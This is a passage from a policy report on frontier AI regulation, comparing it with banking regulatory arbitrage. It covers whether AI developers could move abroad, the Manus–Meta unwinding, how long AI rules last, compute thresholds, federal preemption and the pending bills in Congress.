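The reserve rule gave banks a reason to use London even when the ceiling did not matter. Suppose depositors want 10% annual interest and the bank must keep 6% of each deposit in reserve. To lend $100 million, it has to take in about $106.4 million and pay depositors $10.64 million a year. A London branch with no reserve requirement pays $10 million, so the bank saves $640,000 a year by recording the deposit there.

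In 1969 market interest rates rose well above the ceiling on what American banks could pay depositors, and the banks lost more than half of their large certificates of deposit. They replaced much of the money by borrowing from their own foreign branches, and the amount they owed those branches more than doubled during the year, to about $15 billion. The Federal Reserve responded by imposing a reserve requirement on additional borrowing from foreign branches. By 1980 the foreign branches of American banks held about $400 billion of assets. Nearly a third was in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, where many branches were little more than accounts that staff in New York kept.

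The rules do not explain all of this growth. Communist governments wanted to keep dollars where the US government could not freeze them, American controls on lending abroad pushed borrowers to London, and oil exporters had large sums to deposit after 1973. By then the Federal Reserve had lifted the interest-rate ceiling on large deposits, yet the market kept growing.

In December 1981 the United States allowed banks to open International Banking Facilities. These are separate sets of accounts inside the United States for business with foreigners, free of reserve requirements and interest ceilings. They attracted well over $100 billion within about a year, but much of it was business that banks had previously recorded elsewhere, especially in the Caribbean. London remained the centre of the market. The government brought some of the accounts home by exempting them from its rules. Doing the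 same for AI would make little sense, because a country that attracted training back by exempting it from reporting would have the chips without the information it wanted.

### Swaps without a guarantee

American banks needed even less effort to avoid some of the swaps rules introduced after the 2008 crisis. Their foreign affiliates traded with a guarantee that the American parent would pay if the affiliate could not. In July 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued guidance that applied many American requirements to guaranteed affiliates. Affiliates with no guarantee could generally trade with other foreign parties without using a clearing house or an American-regulated trading platform.

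*U.S. banks moved billions of dollars in trades beyond Washington's reach* (Levinson, 2015), a Reuters investigation, found that 95% of the trading volume in certain American swaps markets had disappeared in less than two years, by December 2014. Banks including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citigroup had changed the wording of some contracts to remove guarantees and shifted other trades to London affiliates. The figure mainly covers trading between dealers, and customers in the United States still traded under American rules.

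Transaction data support the finding that trading moved. *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2020) found that the new platform rule caused dealers to move their trading with each other in euro swaps from the United States to Europe. The rule also benefited those who stayed, improving measures of how easy it was to trade by 12–19% in the contracts it affected most.

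A parent company may still be exposed to an affiliate's losses after it removes a guarantee. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets onto its own books from investment funds it had no legal duty to rescue. In 2016 the CFTC therefore applied its rule on collateral to foreign affiliates whose accounts the American parent includes in its own, with or without a guarantee. That October it proposed extending the same test to other rules, but it never adopted the proposal. A 2020 rule left most unguaranteed affiliates of American banks outside those other requirements.

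A developer could use a similar gap if a law covered only some of its companies. The American reporting proposal of 2024 covered foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries, and the test the CFTC adopted in 2016 would have closed that gap. Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many small sites could escape rules that apply only to large clusters, so a reporting duty should cover the developer's whole run.

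### Could an American developer leave?

Emigration is much harder for a frontier developer than for a bank deposit. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the government could stop a developer from going, and probably would. It considers a company that wants to be free of American power altogether. Moving the head office to Toronto while renting chips in Texas would not achieve that. The argument has four premises:

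1. Export controls let the president stop a company from taking its chips abroad.
2. Emergency economic powers let him block the payments and contracts that a move requires.
3. A company that left its American chips, banks, staff and model weights behind could not stay at the frontier.
4. The president would have strong political support for using these powers.

The first premise is the most secure. Under the existing controls, taking a chip out of the country counts as an export even if its owner keeps it. A developer could hardly move its chips secretly. Redwood thinks a frontier company would need to move millions, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Officials could also stop the developer from buying replacements by threatening to cut manufacturers off from American equipment and software.

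The emergency powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. A company moving abroad would almost certainly need such a transaction, for example to lease a foreign data centre. The president does not need a vote in Congress, and violating his order is a crime. The courts have ruled against Trump's tariffs under this law, but Redwood thinks this matters little here because tariffs are taxes, not outright restrictions.

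As evidence that AI companies depend on the United States, Redwood points out that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres there. A company under American sanctions would also lose its American investors and every foreign bank that wants to do business in the United States, so it might struggle to pay salaries. Relocating would also require hundreds or thousands of employees to agree to move.

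The evidence for political will is less direct. Redwood compares the shock of a company leaving to that of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It expects the government to act even against a move to an ally, because the United States has pressured allies before over bank secrecy, chips and sanctions on Iran. It concludes that lawmakers should not take a threat to leave very seriously.

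#### Where the argument is weaker

Redwood says that moving model weights abroad would be illegal, but the export rule of November 2026 removed the general control on them. The government would need a new order to block a transfer. It showed with Anthropic in June that it can issue one, but a company can send a two-terabyte file over a fast connection in under half an hour.

The 1977 Act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are information too. The exemption does not protect information already under certain export controls, so the government would have a stronger case if it restricted the weights before a company tried to move them.

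American law also does not generally stop engineers from taking jobs abroad. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris. Redwood accepts that people could leave with their own money, but expects them to fall behind without the chips and the weights. That seems right for the next year or two, but over ten years people may matter more than today's chips, which will be obsolete by then.

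A company can also move its legal home abroad without moving its managers. The medical-device maker Medtronic became legally Irish in 2015, when it bought an Irish company, and kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota. Such a move would do little to help a company avoid a rule based on where its managers work, but it might let the company avoid one that applies only to companies incorporated in the United States.

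Gradual growth abroad is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose a developer has a million chips, all in the United States, and increases its total by 50% a year, putting half of the new chips abroad. After four years it has about 5.1 million chips, 40% of them abroad, without having moved any out of the United States. Redwood expects a gradual exit to provoke a backlash too, but so far the government has encouraged some building abroad, including in the Gulf. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* notes that the November rule's licence exemption for American companies also covers their foreign subsidiaries.

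That exemption would also discourage a developer from taking the last step of moving its headquarters abroad, because it could then lose the exemption. Until it moves, the American government can still give orders to the parent company, although foreign governments would control access to 40% of the company's chips.

The political will to stop a developer from leaving could also change, so a regulator cannot count on the president using the powers available. The Trump administration has been more willing than its predecessor to sell chips abroad. Redwood distinguishes those sales from a developer's departure because the sales earn money for American companies and a departure would not. But a president might still let a developer move to an allied country in exchange for investment, or welcome the departure of a company he disliked.

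The argument does not help a state such as California, which has no export controls and cannot stop a developer from moving to Texas.

### Manus and the sale that Beijing undid

Manus, which makes a general-purpose AI agent, is one company that left China. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025, closed its Chinese offices in July and moved to Singapore. It moved without seeking Chinese approval, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, and so avoided both American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. Meta bought the company in December for more than $2 billion.

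China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January 2026. Regulators summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale.

Many observers doubted that Beijing could enforce its decision. Manus's staff were already in Meta's Singapore offices and its investors had been paid. The Straits Times' *Beijing sends warning on ‘de-Chinaing’* quoted an analyst who called the decision "largely symbolic", and reported that Meta had already built Manus's code into its services. Meta's main apps are banned in China, so Beijing had little to threaten the company with.

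The companies still separated. Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus formally became independent again on 1 September, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In October, Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese company Tencent. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that Manus had considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong share listing.

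Beijing undid the sale of Manus, but the company has not moved back to China. It is still based in Singapore, and its founders appeared at a product launch there in September, according to La Gazette France's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. It is now also hiring teams to build products for China. Meta's engineers kept whatever they had learned from Manus's code before the sale was undone.

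The case supports Redwood's view that a government will go to great lengths to keep an AI company from a rival. But China had power largely because the founders were inside its borders, and an American president would find it much harder to detain executives who had broken no law. Manus is also a poor test of whether *training* can move, because its agent runs on Western models rather than one of its own. It therefore had few chips to leave behind, and M was small.

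#### Has the crackdown kept others at home?

China has since turned its response to Manus into general rules, which took effect on 1 July. ARY News' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that the rules prohibit companies from transferring restricted technology by sending staff abroad without approval. The rules also give Beijing a formal basis for undoing completed foreign deals. The authorities have also reportedly restricted foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *China tightens rules on outbound investment*.

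Some companies that want to list in China have brought their holding companies back from places like the Cayman Islands. But Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* finds that founders are still going to Singapore, though more discreetly. Some now start their companies there so they have nothing to move later. One text-recognition software company is registered in Singapore, while contractors in Chengdu do most of its engineering. Its managers think investors would value it at ten to 15 times as much in America as in China.

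At that price, a founder will accept a lot of legal risk. American AI start-ups raised nearly $270 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 13 times as much as Chinese ones, according to a KPMG report cited in AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall*. An American developer that emigrated would give up that advantage, which makes L very large.

### Foreign rivals and open models

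If companies are unlikely to move abroad, the larger effect of a strict rule may be to help foreign competitors. The size of that effect depends largely on how close those competitors are. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it put the best open models about three months behind the leaders. Both averages predate the newest models and rely on benchmarks, which can make a model look better than it is in ordinary use.

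Chinese developers are only a few months behind, but they have not become rich. Hindustan Times reports that shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the most promising, have fallen by 91% and 85% from their highs this year during a price war. Founders in China also complain that Anthropic and OpenAI are making it harder to use their models there, which suggests that Chinese models are not yet a full substitute.

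How much a rule helps rivals depends on whether it delays work. Suppose rivals are seven months behind an American developer. Reporting a training run takes staff time but doesn't delay the run, so the gap stays the same. A 30-day review before release narrows the gap to six months, and it need not narrow further if the developer trains its next model during the review. If a regulator must approve each run in advance and takes two months each time, the delays can add up to six months over three models trained one after another, leaving the developer with a one-month lead.

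This calculation assumes that the rivals keep their pace. They would probably slow somewhat, since they learn from the leaders' published research and train their models on answers from the leaders' models.

A rule that relies on withholding market access is also harder to enforce against open models, because a foreign developer can release the weights without having an office, customer or contract in the country. The government can still regulate domestic companies that use the model, but it cannot take back downloaded copies. For models sold as a service, it can reduce the foreign advantage by requiring the same reports from every seller. Domestic developers would still bear the cost of any additional domestic rule when they compete for customers abroad.

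## How long such requirements last

A company deciding whether to move abroad to escape a rule has to guess how long the rule will last, and so does a regulator deciding whether to hire experts to apply it. A rule can fail to last in three ways:

- *Repeal.* A legislature, president, agency or court removes or weakens it, or it reaches an expiry date that nobody extends.
- *Non-enforcement.* It stays on the books, but officials keep postponing it or don't check whether companies comply. The changes to Form PF, which regulators have now postponed four times, are close to this.
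- *Obsolescence.* Officials enforce it, but the technology has changed so much that the rule's definition no longer covers the right activity.

The table gives nine rules as they stood in early December 2026. Seven concern AI and two concern finance.

| Rule | Adopted | Legal form | Fate | Time in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Nearly 15 months |
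| Commerce reporting rule | Proposed September 2024 | Agency rule | Never finished | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Agency rule | Withdrawal announced in May 2025 | 4 months, but companies never had to comply |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | State statute | In force since January 2026 | 11 months so far |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | State statute | Amended in March 2026; starts in January 2027 | None yet |
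| EU duties on general-purpose models | June 2024 | EU regulation | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 16 months so far |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | State statute | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect | None |
| $50 billion threshold for stricter bank rules | July 2010 | Federal statute | Raised to $250 billion in May 2018 | Nearly 8 years |
| Consolidated Audit Trail for securities | July 2012 | Agency rule | Brokers began reporting in June 2020; reduced in 2025 | 6 years of reports |

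Developers reported under Biden's order for only about a year. Boak (2024) wrote in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* on 29 January 2024 that the reports were about to begin, and Trump revoked the order the following January. A second order, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that obstructed the new policy. The Commerce Department only had to stop work on its reporting rule.

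The Diffusion Rule rested on a 2018 export-control statute, not on Biden's order. The new administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. The statute is still in force, and the department used its export powers again for the November 2026 rule. An agency can therefore drop a location rule quickly and write another almost as quickly.

### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

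The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks complained that they were being treated like Wall Street giants, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, but in 2019 it decided to apply only some of those rules.

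Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found that the 2018 and 2019 changes had lowered the standards for the bank and made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and 17% short in February 2023.

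The review mostly blamed the bank's managers, though, and supervisors who were slow to act on what they already knew. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Randal Quarles, who led the Federal Reserve's supervision in 2019, denied that the looser rules were responsible. Keeping the lower threshold would have given supervisors an earlier and clearer breach to act on, but nobody can say whether they would have acted.

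### Fourteen years of the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to explain this "flash crash", because no single database recorded who had placed which orders. In 2012 the SEC told the stock exchanges and FINRA to build one.

The SEC did not approve their plan until 2016. In 2019 they replaced their first contractor, which had missed its deadline, with a subsidiary of FINRA. Brokers sent their first reports in June 2020, eight years after the SEC adopted the rule.

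Opponents then attacked the database over privacy and cost. Plaintiffs in one lawsuit argued that collecting every investor's trades without a warrant was unconstitutional. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth, which made it harder to trace a suspicious trade to a person. That July a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement for the database because the SEC had let the exchanges pass the whole cost on to brokers without properly explaining why, and had relied on an outdated cost estimate.

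An AI reporting system would be far smaller and cheaper, but the funding case shows a risk of charging developers for their own oversight. If the agency doesn't justify how it divides the bill, a court may cancel the charges years later.

### What the survivors have in common

The American AI rules that depended on the president or an agency are gone. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU duties all rest on legislation, which takes a majority to repeal, whereas Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own. But Governor Newsom signed SB 53 only 14 months ago, so it has not yet lasted as long as Biden's order did. It also has not yet been through a change of governor, which will happen in January.

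Legislation did not protect the bank threshold or the Colorado AI Act either. The Colorado law concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version had lost many important safety and testing requirements.

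Funding a regulator well seems to protect requirements more against neglect than against repeal. The Federal Reserve funds itself, yet it helped to loosen the bank rules. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), by a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that some states lack the staff and powers to make their AI laws effective. Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules for its audits, and developers will choose and pay their own auditors. In California, xAI met the requirement to publish a safety framework with a short and general document, and the state had no realistic way to demand a better one.

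Companies that operate nationally would rather follow one rule than several, so they have a reason to tolerate a state law that matches other states' laws. New York's amendment brought its law closer to California's. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the amendment removed a $100 million minimum training cost and stopped covering distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. These changes probably made the law easier for the industry to accept, but they also narrowed it.

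A rule can also last longer when several states adopt it together. If California repealed its law, a developer would still have to comply in New York and Illinois. Changing the duties the EU imposes takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. However, Congress could override all three American state laws with a single clause.

Nine cases are too few to separate these influences. If each of the three surviving AI laws had an even chance of lasting this long, all three would survive by luck one time in eight, and more often if their fates are linked, as California's and New York's are. The table also leaves out proposals that never became law, such as SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

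### How compute thresholds age

When Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation says the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed halves every h months, a developer can after t months match a model that once took C₀ operations by using only

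C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that h was about eight months. On that estimate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^24 in December 2026, 38 months later, which is below even the European threshold. Their range for h was five to 14 months, so the reduction in compute could be between sevenfold and 190-fold. Their data covered only pretraining up to 2023.

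A fixed threshold covers more models every year and misses some that are as capable as the ones it was written for. Lawmakers have to raise it if they want to single out the few most advanced models, or lower it if they want to cover every model able to cause a particular harm.

A regulator with ten experts cannot study 200 models properly, which is a better reason for raising the threshold than the one the Center for Data Innovation gives. The Center wants to keep the category small and treats 200 covered models as a departure from the original purpose, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is no safer because 200 others could do the same.

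#### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

California and the EU both count reinforcement learning towards total training compute, so a developer can't avoid their thresholds by moving compute from pretraining to this later stage. But this makes the total a worse guide to what a model can do, because the same number of operations can add very different amounts of capability at the two stages.

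Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that larger pretraining runs were already bringing smaller gains, partly because developers were running short of good text. The essay cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens exist worldwide, while leading models were trained on around 15 trillion. If pretraining stalls, more companies can catch up with the leaders at that stage and compete on reasoning instead. Regulators would then have more developers to watch and less idea of which to watch first. Epoch AI's projection assumes instead that training runs will keep growing, but a fixed threshold works badly in either case.

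The thresholds also exclude the computing used to run a model after training. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP for each token it writes. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and a million tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^18. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold, and let it reason long enough to outperform a covered model that answers quickly.

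### What could replace them?

Lawmakers' three main alternatives are how much a developer spends, how a model performs on tests of dangerous skills, and an agency's decision to designate it.

| Test | Available before training? | How it ages | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | The same capability takes less computing | Train a smaller model and use more computing per answer |
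| Spending | Yes, approximately | The same money buys more computing | Split the work between companies, or get chips free from a backer |
| Capability tests | No | Models outgrow old tests | Hold the model back during the test |
| Designation | Only if the agency knows of the plan | The agency can update its criteria | Keep the model secret |

A threshold based on the cost of a single training run becomes outdated quickly. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. If computing became just over 28% cheaper, such a run would fall below the $100 million minimum that New York has removed. The FRONTIER bill uses a developer's total spending over three years, which is harder to get around because it also includes research and failed runs. This test could still miss a foreign laboratory whose government supplies the chips.

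Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. But officials can test a model only once it exists, so they cannot use these tests to decide who must give notice before a training run.

The EU already combines several of these methods. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, though Parliament or the member states can object. California only has to reassess its definition every year, and changing it would require the legislature to act. Caputo doubts the European method because it relies on the Commission knowing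 which developers matter, which gets harder as their number grows.

Compute still seems the best first filter for reports before training, with total spending as an alternative. An agency should also be able to designate models that the filter misses, subject to quick court review.

### Federal preemption of state laws

Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Lawyers call both preemption. Preemption is the main threat to the California, New York and Illinois laws.

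Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws broadly. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation.

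EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to preempt state law in this way. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, but the administration can still discourage states by suing them, withholding money or lobbying their legislators. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports that passed a House committee without dissent. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it next session.

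Proposals in Congress have become narrower during 2026:

- The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, a provision that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put in its headline.
- The July bill would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the three state laws.
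- The November revision would set a minimum, or "floor". A state law that protects people better than the federal one would survive.

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, because the Commerce Department can write and enforce detailed rules better than any state agency. Bullock still judged the draft harmful overall, because courts would probably interpret its ban on state laws broadly. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers also opposed the draft. One of them, Fiefia, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

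Under the floor, it can be unclear whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. A state might, for example, set a shorter deadline for incident reports than Congress but define an incident more narrowly. Somebody would then have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause, and developers could spend years litigating this.

Industry argues that conflicting state laws are expensive, especially for small companies, and that one national rule should replace them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The complaint is weak for frontier laws because they apply to a few very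 large developers, and California, New York and Illinois all use the same compute threshold.

### The Defense Production Act

A president could try using the Defense Production Act again to require reports on training runs without waiting for Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Act lets the president obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce it. The argument for using it is that the government cannot prepare industry for national defence without knowing what industry can do.

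It is unsettled whether this extends to AI safety reports. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* asked whether Biden's compulsory disclosures fell within the Defense Production Act, and National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* listed them among recent "overreaches". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also criticised this use of a Cold War law. Trump revoked Biden's order before any court ruled on the question. He has since said that the Act and other existing laws are enough to control AI in an emergency. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports experts' warnings that nobody has tested such powers on frontier models.

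The Act also has an expiry date, which Congress has recently extended by only a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and later extended it to 30 September, according to a February 2026 update. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap funding law containing such extensions passed both chambers by large majorities and took effect.

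Government funding runs out on the same day. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) counts another short extension into early 2027 among the likely outcomes. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950 and let it lapse only twice in the past 40 years, so a long gap is unlikely. If the Act did lapse, the government would lose the power to demand information but keep a separate power to make voluntary agreements with industry.

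A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. The higher fine would be only 0.04% of the cost of the $250 million training run in the earlier example. Even if the reports had a secure legal basis, a later president could end them as easily as Trump did.

### The pending bills after the November elections

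Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which would make a rule requiring domestic training harder to carry out.

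Democrats cannot pass a frontier AI law with those majorities alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a united Democratic party needs four Republicans. The bill also needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. An override would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes.

Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress and has to be reintroduced. The MONITOR Act, which is only days old, will almost certainly lapse, and the FRONTIER Act probably will too. The chip-tracking and export measures are more likely to pass because they can be included in the annual defence bill, so Congress may pass new location rules before any reporting rule.

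FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work, including internal use, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill has a head start over the other frontier bills because it already has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. But its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the November changes, and Lori Trahan may proceed without him. Doing so could satisfy Democrats who want to keep state laws but lose her the Republican votes she needs in the Senate.

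Some of the resistance comes from people who want stronger rules. A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about advanced AI, and other Democrats prefer a ban on superintelligence or a pause until a new agency exists. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

Incident reports and outside audits seem most likely to become law, since companies have already accepted audits under Trump's accord. They have also promised to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. Trump seems much less likely to sign a law requiring approval before release, although *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the current framework as licensing in practice. The administration had not published that framework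 by mid-October, and officials can change an unpublished framework without a vote or public notice.
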